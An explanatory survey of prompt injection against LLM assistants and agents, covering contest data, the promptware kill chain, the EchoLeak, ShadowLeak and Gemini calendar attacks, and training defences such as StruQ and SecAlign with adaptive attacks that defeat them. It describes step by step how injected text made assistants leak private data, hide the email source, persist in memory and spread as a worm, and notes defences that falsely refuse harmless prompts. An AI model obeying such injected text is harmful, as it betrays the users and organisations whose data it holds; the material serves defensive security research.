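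The contest figures count all attempts, most of which failed. Of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions in the collection, 1.4% succeeded. In another contest, where participants tried to extract a secret from a system prompt, 4.9% did, and the combined rate was 2.2%. Obfuscation may be popular because it works against detectors, or because participants expected it to. The comparison also comes from a single email contest, and attackers of a coding agent might prefer other techniques.

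A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned all the labels and quoted the words that supported each one. Damianakis then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. Their agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. But nearly every injection counts as instruction manipulation, and that class makes up about half of the class labels on the benchmark templates. Agreement on it is almost automatic, so 0.97 somewhat overstates how well the model handled the harder decisions.

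Damianakis also helped design the taxonomy, so his check shows that the model applies the rules much as he does, but not that independent readers would apply them the same way. The researchers also did not compare labels from different model families. An error of a few percentage points would hardly affect the gap between 5% and 69% for obfuscation, but small differences between benchmarks are less reliable.

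### What a passing score covers

Withstanding a standard attack in all 629 original AgentDojo cases is weak evidence that an agent would resist a forged tool description or an attacker who keeps revising the text. The cases share 27 injection tasks and repeat the same attack wording, so they are not independent trials. If they were, a perfect result would be strong evidence that the attack works less than 0.5% of the time, because an attack with a 0.5% success rate has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 629 tries. AgentDojo's labelled templates also include no scenario framing or output coercion, and its injections normally arrive in tool outputs rather than tool descriptions.

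Abdelnabi and colleagues found such a gap when they replayed contest attacks on models that had done well elsewhere. They cite a success rate of at most 0.2% for GPT-5 on earlier agent benchmarks, but the contest attacks made it call the mail tool without permission 22.8% of the time. The rate for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from under 5% on earlier benchmarks to 32% on the contest attacks. These replays counted any unauthorised tool call as a success, so the rates aren't comparable with the contest's 0.8%.

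Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks cover all six classes and include attacks by people who can adapt to the defence. LLMail-Inject includes such attacks, but they all aim to send an email. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model rewrite successful attacks for other goals, 28% got GPT-4o to upload a file to the attacker and 45% got it to delete calendar entries. An agent that can upload files or delete calendar entries needs to be tested on those actions too, even if it never sends an unauthorised email.

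## Attacks in seven stages: the promptware kill chain and EchoLeak

An attack on the simulated mail assistant in LLMail-Inject ended when the assistant sent an email. On a real product, injected text can stay in a mailbox for weeks, get into an assistant's memory, or spread to other people's assistants in outgoing mail. Brodt and colleagues describe such attacks with a kill chain, which divides an attack into successive stages so that defenders can look for ways to interrupt each one. They adapted the idea to language models from a kill chain for ordinary computer intrusions that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011.

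"Promptware" is a name for the attacker's prompt, by analogy with malware, because it does harm through the application's model, data and permissions. The name covers injections in images and sound as well as text. It excludes attacks that exploit ordinary programming errors, such as memory bugs, even in LLM-integrated applications.

### The seven stages

| Stage | What the attacker gains | Application property that permits it | Control that could interrupt it |
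|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The injected text is in the model's context | The model reads content that outsiders can write | Screening content before the model reads it |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or system prompt forbids | The model learned the limit, and nothing else enforces it | Further training, or marking untrusted text |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text finds out what it can reach | The model can describe its own tools and data | None in the paper |
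| Persistence | The injected text affects later requests | The application reuses stored content or keeps a memory | User approval of new memories, or cleaning of stored content |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new instructions | The application fetches content from the internet | Screening the fetched content |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or people | Applications share data and have broad permissions | Giving the model only the tools that each step needs |
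| Actions on objective | The attacker does the intended harm | The application can access private data or take actions | User approval, or running actions in an isolated environment |

Initial access is complete once the attacker's text is in the model's context, whether or not the model follows it. Brodt and colleagues equate the next stage, privilege escalation, with jailbreaking. On an ordinary computer, an attacker might escalate privileges by turning a guest account into an administrator's. A model has no accounts, so escalation here means getting it to do things it is able to do but has been trained or told not to do. HouYi's three components operate only in these two stages.

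In Lockheed Martin's kill chain, attackers do reconnaissance before they break in, much as a HouYi attack starts by working out what an application is for. Promptware does reconnaissance after the break-in, by getting the model to list the files, tools and memory it can reach. This helps an attacker who plants text on a web page without knowing which applications will read it, but an attacker who targets one particular product can skip this step.

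Persistence takes two forms. The attacker's instructions can remain in a planted email or document, which the application retrieves only when a user asks something that matches it. They can also be stored in an assistant's long-term memory, which is stronger because the entry becomes part of every later conversation, whatever the user asks.

In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used ChatGPT's memory to demonstrate command and control. A web page got ChatGPT to save a memory with an instruction to check a public website for new instructions. Rehberger could then change what ChatGPT did without planting another memory.

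Morris II, an experimental worm from March 2024, is an example of lateral movement. It arrived in an email and made the recipient's mail assistant copy the injected text into outgoing messages, where other people's assistants would read it.

Initial access and actions on objective are the only stages that appear in every attack Brodt and colleagues reviewed. Attackers can skip reconnaissance, persistence and lateral movement, and they don't need privilege escalation if they ask for something the model would do anyway. Command and control is also optional, but it requires both persistence and an application that fetches content from the internet. A developer who keeps outsiders' text out of memory therefore makes command and control harder too. Attackers may also merge stages or carry out several at once.

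Brodt and colleagues assess 21 kinds of control and class only two as purely preventive: designs such as CaMeL that keep instructions and data apart, and isolated environments for the model's actions. Both seriously restrict what the application can do. Most of the others make an attack less likely or limit the damage.

They conclude that researchers have neglected the later stages. This fits the number of controls they found for reconnaissance (none), command and control (three), and lateral movement (three). It fits actions on objective less well, since they count seven controls there but describe only three under initial access.

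### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the service in May and published an advisory about the vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) on 11 June.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of the attack. An attacker could send an employee one email from any outside address, and Copilot would later pass private data to the attacker. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

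A trust boundary separates parts of a system that should have different levels of trust. EchoLeak crossed four:

| Step | Boundary | Microsoft's control | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the email | From an outside sender to the model's context | A classifier for injections | The email looked like a request to the employee |
| The model picks out private data | From outside email to internal data | None that kept the two apart | Copilot could read both |
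| Copilot puts the data in a web address in its answer | From the model's output to the employee's screen | A filter for outside links | The filter missed some ways of writing a link |
| The browser loads that address as an image | From the browser to the internet | A list of permitted sites | A permitted Microsoft service passed the request on |

The researchers' email never mentioned an AI. Ravia acknowledges that such an email is hard to detect because its instructions could easily be meant for a person. To make Copilot more likely to retrieve it, the researchers made the email long and covered many workplace subjects, so that it would match many questions.

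Ravia calls the failure at the second boundary an "LLM scope violation". Text from outside the organisation directed the model to private data inside it without the employee's consent. This is the confused-deputy problem that David C described.

The researchers then worked on getting the data out. Their first version displayed a link with private data in its address, and the employee had to click it. An image would remove the need for a click because browsers load images automatically, but Copilot's page allowed images only from sites on Microsoft's list. The researchers found a Microsoft service on the list that would fetch an outside address, but the employee first had to accept an invitation from the attacker. Another service on the list would fetch an outside address without an invitation.

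The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Brodt and colleagues identify four of the seven stages in EchoLeak: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and actions on objective. The failures of the link filter and the list of permitted sites both fall under the last stage, because the kill chain has no separate stage for getting data out. A developer who uses the seven stages as a checklist should therefore split the last one into smaller steps, so that these two failures, which need different fixes, are not treated as one.

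Microsoft scored the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both records list the attack as requiring no account and no action by the user.

Microsoft said in its disclosure that attackers had not exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia goes further, writing that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports only "no known exploitation", which is the safer wording because the attack was designed to leave the employee little to notice.

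Ravia also calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an LLM application that adversaries could have used as a weapon. That is hard to accept, because Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar attack on the same product. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak's main advance was that it worked without the click that Rehberger's attack needed.

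### What the repair changed

Microsoft's public entry doesn't explain how Microsoft fixed the flaw. The copy in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw in one sentence, as one that could let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network through "AI command injection". The vulnerability database GCVE tags the affected product as an exclusively hosted service, so Microsoft made the change on its own servers and customers had nothing to install.

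Reddy and Gujral report, without giving a source, that Microsoft made two changes. It reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts, which would restore the boundary between outside email and internal data. It also reportedly began removing images and the kind of link used in EchoLeak from incoming outside content, so the model would be less likely to see the attacker's address.

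Microsoft (2025) explains its general approach to defence in a July post that does not name EchoLeak. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Its injection classifier is probabilistic. After Rehberger reported an earlier way of stealing data through images, Microsoft blocked that method deterministically and took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

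Microsoft assumes that some injections will get through and tries to make them harmless. If it fixed EchoLeak this way, it closed a route for data to leave Copilot, but a well-disguised email could still influence the model.

A later case fits this reading. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another way to steal emails, calendar entries and files through the enterprise search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a prompt injection combined with two ordinary web flaws. The injected text was in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and the victim had to click the link once. According to The Next Web, Microsoft called the flaw critical, although it scored only 6.5 on the standard severity scale.

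SearchLeak's injected text entered by a different route from EchoLeak's, so it doesn't show that the EchoLeak repair failed. Removing links from incoming email would not have stopped SearchLeak, so a developer who closes one route still has to find the others.

Customers probably could not have prevented EchoLeak, but they could have reduced the possible damage. Ravia writes that, as far as his team knows, no administrator setting could have stopped the attack. Microsoft's post describes sensitivity labels and access rules that limit which files Copilot may use. These restrictions would not have stopped the email from working, but they would have kept Copilot from leaking files it could not read.

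Reddy and Gujral also compare eight defences against an attack like EchoLeak. In their table, four stop the zero-click leak: limits on web addresses, a strict list of permitted sites, a controlled relay for images, and human approval. Tagging outside text and using only internal sources by default both fail. The ranking is plausible but theoretical, since Reddy and Gujral mention "our tests" when explaining the table but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. They also write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

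### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that had already worked on a dozen products. By his "lethal trifecta" test, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an application that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out.

Copilot met all three conditions. It could read the employee's files, it read mail from strangers, and its answers could make the browser contact an outside server. A developer can stop this kind of theft by removing any one of these, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to get instructions to the model, or no way to send the data out. In the last case, the injected text might still mislead the employee.

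The test is useful because a developer can apply it without estimating how often a model follows injected instructions. It is harder to apply than it sounds, mainly because the routes by which data can leave can be hard to recognise. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send email on its own, and its designers had restricted both links and images. Data could still leave because the page that displayed Copilot's answers loaded images automatically.

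According to Microsoft's post, an application may also leak data through a link that the user clicks or through a tool, for example by writing to a public code repository. Even observing whether the model has called a certain tool gives an outsider one bit of information, and repeated calls could reveal more.

A list of permitted sites only helps while every site on it is trustworthy. Brodt and colleagues' review includes an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in which researchers noticed that one permitted domain had expired. They bought it for $5 and could then receive customer records there.

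Controls on the user's own computer may miss a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent look for sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that contained that data. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring software might record nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

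The three conditions cover only data theft. Even if an agent has no way to send data out, an injection can still make it delete files or approve a bad payment.

### A calendar invitation that opened a video call

*Invitation Is All You Need*, an August 2025 study by Nassi, Cohen and Yair, is about this wider kind of harm. Nassi also co-wrote the kill chain paper. Its appendix describes one of the study's attacks on Google Assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini model.

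The attacker sent the victim a Google Calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title. The instructions gave the assistant a new role and made it wait until the victim typed an ordinary word of thanks or approval. The assistant then opened a Zoom link, and the victim's camera began streaming video to the attacker.

Some agents fix their plan before they read outside content, so injected text cannot add a new action to the current request. This attack avoided that restriction by delaying the action until a later turn, when the user seemed to have triggered it.

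Brodt and colleagues count five stages, the same four as for EchoLeak plus lateral movement, which they add because the assistant used its permissions on the phone to start another application. In both attacks, an outsider sent something that people normally accept from strangers, and nothing happened until the assistant retrieved it.

The two attacks call for different controls, though. EchoLeak depended on an image in Copilot's answer, so Microsoft could block it by restricting what that answer could load. The calendar attack needed no image, so a better defence would be to ask the user to confirm before the assistant opens a video call, or to deny the assistant permission to start other applications when its task is to read a calendar.

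### Counting stages in 36 attacks

EchoLeak and the calendar attack are two of 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues reviewed, dating from February 2023 to January 2026. Their main table lists the stages of each attack, and counting them gives these totals:

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
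| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) |

The paper gives the number of attacks with four or more stages as "at least twenty-one" in its abstract and "at least fifteen" in its introduction. The table supports 22, of which 15 are from 2025 and January 2026.

None of the 36 attacks has more than five stages. Persistence appears in 17 of them and lateral movement in 11, but command and control appears in only two and reconnaissance in only one.

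The average number of stages per attack rose from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in the last period. Brodt and colleagues describe the increase as steady, but most of it came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on only three attacks. Part of the increase probably reflects changes in the products, since attacks could persist in an assistant's memory only after assistants were given memory. Seven of the 21 most recent attacks were on coding assistants, which can run programs and often have access to passwords and keys.

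Most of the entries are demonstrations by researchers, so the review shows what is possible better than it shows what criminals do. Rehberger is the source of 12 of the 36, and Nassi co-wrote three of the nine attacks with five stages, including the only one with reconnaissance. Criminals' attacks may need fewer stages, since someone who only wants to steal a file doesn't need the attack to spread, as a researcher demonstrating a worm does. The paper doesn't explain how its authors chose the 36, and if they favoured striking cases, the average would be too high.

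Some attacks have caused real losses. In November 2024, someone used a three-stage attack to make Freysa, an AI agent in control of a cryptocurrency wallet, transfer about $47,000.

Attackers are also planting injections on the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures measure planted texts rather than successful attacks, and they don't show how many stages the attackers planned.

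### How much depends on the labels

Brodt and colleagues assigned the stages themselves and don't report any independent check. Several of their choices are debatable. EchoLeak counts as persistent because the email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. But almost any indirect injection has to be stored somewhere until it is retrieved, and a single retrieval was enough for the theft. Persistence may just be a second description of the same planted email. In another attack, on Microsoft Copilot, the injected instructions lasted only one session, although the paper defines persistence as lasting across sessions.

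The label for privilege escalation matters even more, because 33 of the 36 attacks have it. Only two of those 33 entries name a jailbreak, both by role play, and a third is a study of jailbreaks that use pictures made of text characters. Ten entries instead list an overridden instruction, and twelve list a bypassed control. By Damianakis and Psounis's distinction, an attack is an injection because it overrides an application's instructions, so it's doubtful whether the override should count as a further stage.

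The total changes a great deal under stricter rules:

| Rule | Attacks with four or more stages |
|---|---|
| As in the paper's table | 22 |
| Content that waits for retrieval is not persistence | 17 |
| Privilege escalation is part of initial access | 9 |
| Both rules | 5 |

The rule about privilege escalation leaves only six possible stages, so part of the drop in the total is automatic. But applying both rules also weakens the trend. Two of the 12 attacks from 2024 then have four or more stages, compared with three of the 21 later ones. The claim that attacks now "routinely" cross four or more stages therefore depends on the paper's labels.

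EchoLeak shows that privilege escalation does not require jailbreaking. The table lists its escalation step as Copilot's automatic mixing of outside and internal content. The attacker did not have to talk the model out of a safety rule, because Copilot's job was to find and summarise company data. Yet an outsider obtained data that only an employee should have been able to read, which Reddy and Gujral call "a novel form of privilege escalation". Training the model to refuse harmful requests would therefore do little against EchoLeak, whereas a rule that keeps outside email away from internal files would address the escalation directly.

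The number of stages is also a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. One attack on the coding agent Devin has only three stages, but it let the attacker run programs on the agent's machine. The attacker could then install conventional malware for persistence and remote control. Brodt and colleagues don't count those last two steps because they no longer involve the language model.

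## Training the model to separate instructions from data: StruQ and SecAlign

At the privilege escalation stage of the promptware kill chain, the model's training is almost the only defence, so improving it is an obvious step to try. StruQ and SecAlign, two methods from the University of California, Berkeley (the second developed with Meta), fine-tune a model on simulated injections so that it follows the application's instruction and not any instructions in the data. Both stop nearly all standard injections, but attackers who adapt their text to the trained model still succeed most of the time.

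### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure the property that such training tries to create. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. A tester can add a probe x, which is a short request, to either input. A model that keeps the two apart should carry out a probe in the instruction but only process one in the data, so its answers should differ:

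sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

D measures how different two distributions of answers are, and E is the average over many examples. A model that joined its inputs into one text would score zero, because moving the probe across the boundary would not change its answers.

This score can't be computed exactly because a model has too many possible answers, so Zverev and colleagues paired each probe with a witness, a word that should appear only if the model carries out the probe. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called, and the witness is "murder".

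Suppose the witness appears in 80 of 100 answers when the probe is in the instruction. In 20 of those 80 cases, it also appears when the probe is in the data. The separation score is the share of the 80 cases in which it doesn't, which is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The utility score is 80%, the share of probes the model carries out when they are in the instruction.

Zverev and colleagues tested nine models on 9,160 examples, with the instruction in the system message and the data in the user message. Separation scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B, but Gemma-2B is a small model that carried out only 36.7% of the probes even when it should have. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below GPT-3.5's 56.6%. The researchers suspect that larger models separate less well because they are better at doing both tasks at once.

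They then tried three remedies. These are the averages for the seven models other than the GPTs:

| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| The best of several prompt templates | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| A string of tokens found by automated search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

A better prompt raised GPT-4's separation to 95.3%, but GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped generate the test examples. It still carried out about 400 probes that it should not have. The probes are harmless questions that nobody revised to get past the model, so the score measures a model's normal behavior better than its resistance to an attacker.

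Fine-tuning came closest to separating instructions from data, but it cut Llama 2's utility from 83.3% to 16.5%. Zverev and colleagues concluded that a true solution would probably need a new approach, such as a different model architecture.

### StruQ: reserved markers, a filter and training

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) borrows its idea from parameterised queries in SQL. In its "structured query", the developer supplies the prompt and the data as two separate inputs. For the restaurant review program, the prompt would be the instruction to write a summary, and the data would be the reviews. Ordinary software, called the front end, then combines the two inputs for the model.

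Many prompt formats mark their sections with plain text, such as a row of hash signs and the word "instruction", and anyone can type the same characters into a review. StruQ replaces this text with five reserved tokens that only the front end may use: one for the hash signs, one for the colon, and three for the words that introduce the instruction, the input and the response.

A filter enforces this rule by deleting from the data any string that would become a reserved token. It also deletes double hash signs, because an attacker could use them to imitate the real marker. The filter repeats until there is nothing left to delete. If the reserved string were STOP, for example, a single pass would turn STSTOPOP into STOP, and only a second pass would remove it.

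The model has never seen the new tokens, so the researchers start each one with the internal representation of the text it replaces. The model's answers were much worse without this step, because fine-tuning was not enough to teach it new tokens from scratch.

The training starts with a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Each example in an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset has a prompt p, data d and a correct response r. StruQ changes the dataset as follows:

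- Half of the examples stay as they are, so that the model remains useful.
- In a quarter, the prompt and data of another example go at the end of the data. The example becomes (p, d + p′ + d′, r).
- In the last quarter, a fake response and fake section markers come before the added prompt, as in a fake completion.

Examples without data stay unchanged. The correct response is always r, so the model learns to answer p and ignore p′. The fake response must differ from r, or the model learns to copy its answer from the data.

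As long as the application puts outside text in the data input, the front end's filter stops an attacker from inserting a real marker, whatever the attacker writes. But the model still processes the instructions and the data together, and only its training keeps it from following instructions in the data. So although StruQ takes the two as separate inputs, like a parameterised query, it doesn't guarantee that the model won't treat data as instructions.

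Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, using 208 examples with a request to print a fixed word at the end of the data. TAP, one of their attacks, has a language model write and revise an injection for each example. GCG, the gradient search described earlier, needs access to the model's internals. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Llama | Llama with StruQ | Mistral | Mistral with StruQ |
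|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Order to ignore the prompt | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake completion with the real markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against StruQ. In a standard comparison of answer quality, Llama's score did not change significantly and Mistral's fell by about one percentage point. StruQ avoided most of the loss of utility that Zverev and colleagues found, although the two groups measured utility differently.

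The zeros in the first two rows are weak evidence that the defense works, since those attacks rarely worked on the original models. The result for fake completions is stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced the real markers with close imitations that the filter would miss, at most 1% of the attacks worked, so the protection must have come partly from the training and not only from the filter.

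Sixty-eight percent of the injections that TAP produced against the StruQ models were closely related to the application's instruction. The injections in StruQ's training data came from random examples and were usually unrelated to the task. As in *LongPIBench*, injected text that suited the task was harder to resist.

### SecAlign: training against the wrong answer as well

StruQ trains the model only to make the correct response more likely. It minimises −log p(y⁺ | x), where x is the whole input, including the simulated injection, and y⁺ is the correct response. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this is too weak for a language model. In a classifier with two labels, making one more likely makes the other less likely, but a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has Vᴸ possible answers of length L, so raising the probability of one good answer may hardly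 affect a particular bad one.

SecAlign therefore trains the model on examples that each contain an input x, a desirable answer y⁺, which responds to the application's instruction, and an undesirable answer y⁻, which responds to the injection. Nobody has to write the undesirable answers, because each injected instruction comes from another example in the dataset, which already includes a correct response to it.

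The model then learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers also use to train models on human preferences. If π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, DPO minimises:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the desirable answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the undesirable one. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, controls how much these changes count. Training aims to make the desirable answer more likely, and the undesirable one less likely, than they were at the start.

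At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training leaves the good answer equally likely but makes the bad one about 500 million times less likely, the bad answer's log-probability falls by 20. The expression in the outer brackets is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

In the researchers' experiments on Llama-7B, StruQ brought the average log-probability of the bad answers down to about −140, while SecAlign brought it down to −300 without making the good answers less likely. The difference also appears in the success rates of the strongest attack on each of two newer models:

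| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

However, the criterion for success was narrow, because an attack counted only if the answer began with the attacker's word. A model that did its proper job and then printed the word would have counted as secure, and Zverev and colleagues had found that capable models often do both tasks.

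### Shortcuts, and what Meta SecAlign changed

SecAlign's tests measured the quality of ordinary answers, but not how well the model worked as an agent. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B. On AgentDojo, the model went from completing 59.8% of ordinary user tasks to completing 6.2%. It also carried out no injected tasks.

The cause was that the simulated injections in the training data were always at the end of the input, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, whatever its source. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after the instructions in the system message, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty answer.

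Meta SecAlign puts half of the ordinary simulated injections at the beginning of the data instead. It also has the undefended model write both example answers, one to the real task without the injection and one to the injection alone. SecAlign had used answers written by an older OpenAI model, so part of the training went into imitating that model's style.

Either change alone left AgentDojo utility at 15.5%, but both together raised it to 84.5%, higher than the undefended model's. Chen and colleagues could not fully explain this gain, and utility fell slightly on the three other models they tested on AgentDojo, so developers shouldn't expect the defence to raise their agents' utility.

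The trained model also became better at handling data that contains commands. It correctly rewrote imperative sentences 78.9% of the time when asked to, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model, which often followed them instead. This matters for the review program because honest reviews also contain commands, such as telling readers to skip the fish.

Other defences have learned similar shortcuts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, presented at the ACL conference, studied models that had learned from labelled examples to reject attacks and accept harmless prompts. They identified three superficial cues that made these models reject or mishandle harmless input:

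| Cue | Effect on harmless input |
|---|---|
| A task comes late in the prompt | Refusals rose from below 10% to as much as 90% |
| The prompt contains one token that is common in attacks | False refusals rose by up to 50% |
| The topic differs from those in the training data | Accuracy fell by up to 40% |

These are worst cases rather than averages. The defences also differ from StruQ and SecAlign, which teach a model to continue with the real task instead of refusing. But the first cue is close to the one SecAlign learned, and relying on it could easily affect ordinary users, since someone who pastes in a long document may well type the question underneath.

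### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish only two sources, the prompt and the data. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) describes OpenAI's method of training a model to give system messages priority over user messages, and user messages priority over tool output. It compares a model without this training to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. The method also covers direct injection, since the user ranks below the developer, who writes the system message.

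*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the original work trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between these three levels. The 2026 paper extends the ranking to five levels and weights violations near the top more heavily in training, because a tool output that overrides the platform's safety rules does more harm than one that overrides a lower-ranked instruction.

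OpenAI used the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, but its training method is private, so outsiders can test only the finished model. In *SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues tested this model by putting an injection in the output of a dummy tool. An injected order to ignore the instructions succeeded only 1% of the time, compared with 0% for SecAlign's own models.

The 1% does not mean that GPT-4o mini resists injections in general. In the CISPA evaluation, an order to ignore the task worked much less well on this model than a bare request. Geng and colleagues' bare requests succeeded on it most of the time.

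### HouYi against models trained for one task

Jatmo, an earlier and more drastic method from Berkeley, fine-tunes a base model on examples of a single task, with no instructions in the training data. A model that has never learned to follow instructions should be unlikely to follow an attacker's. According to *StruQ*, Jatmo reduced attack success to below 1%, but every new task requires another model.

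In December 2025, Suri and McCrae used Jatmo to train the three review-summarising models that they attacked with their modified HouYi. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same summaries. They tried 72 injections that asked for a fixed word at the end of the answer and 72 that asked for the current date:

| Model | Fixed word | Current date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
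| Llama 2, 7 billion | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |

HouYi's researchers suggested that three of their five failures occurred because those applications used models specialised for one domain. Suri and McCrae's results support this explanation only in part. The three base models resisted most of the injections, but GPT-3.5 had the same narrow training and resisted none, so narrow training isn't enough by itself. A model's earlier training probably matters more, since GPT-3.5 had already been trained to follow instructions. However, GPT-3.5 is also much larger than the base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

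The two studies also count resistance differently. HouYi's researchers called an application vulnerable if at least one injection worked. All three specialised models were vulnerable by that criterion, since even the lowest rate in the table, 5.6%, is four successes out of 72. If StoryCraft or CopyBot did withstand HouYi's search, something besides a specialised model may have helped, such as a filter or a strict output format.

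Suri and McCrae also report that models that wrote better summaries were easier to inject. They measured quality by overlap with reference summaries written by GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5's own high score was almost guaranteed. Among the other three models, the best summariser was the easiest to inject, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Most of the results so far come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence, but a real attacker can study a product and revise the text until it works. CAISI measured the effect of such adaptation in the AgentDojo environments, using the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as in its test of retries. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random selection of user tasks in the office workspace and tried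 them on the other tasks there. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments, which the testers had not designed them for. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare an injection against the model without knowing much about the application around it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. For each, they chose whichever of their attacks seemed most likely to work. Some attacks used the model's gradients, some trained another language model to write injections, and some had a language model revise the most successful injections. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants.

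StruQ failed in every case they tested. Most of the successful injections imitated system instructions, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise StruQ's simulated attacks rather than to ignore everything in the data. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate on AgentDojo rose from 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with the search. Other defences against injection did little better:

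| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks off part of the prompt | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the data | over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | detect injections | over 90% |
| PIGuard | detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | runs the model again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

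In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants together broke all the scenarios. Automated attacks can therefore reveal that a defence is weak, but resisting them is poor evidence that it is strong.

The search revises its text over many attempts, so 96% is presumably the share of cases in which it eventually succeeded, not the chance that a single email works. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not measure how much harder each defence made the attack.

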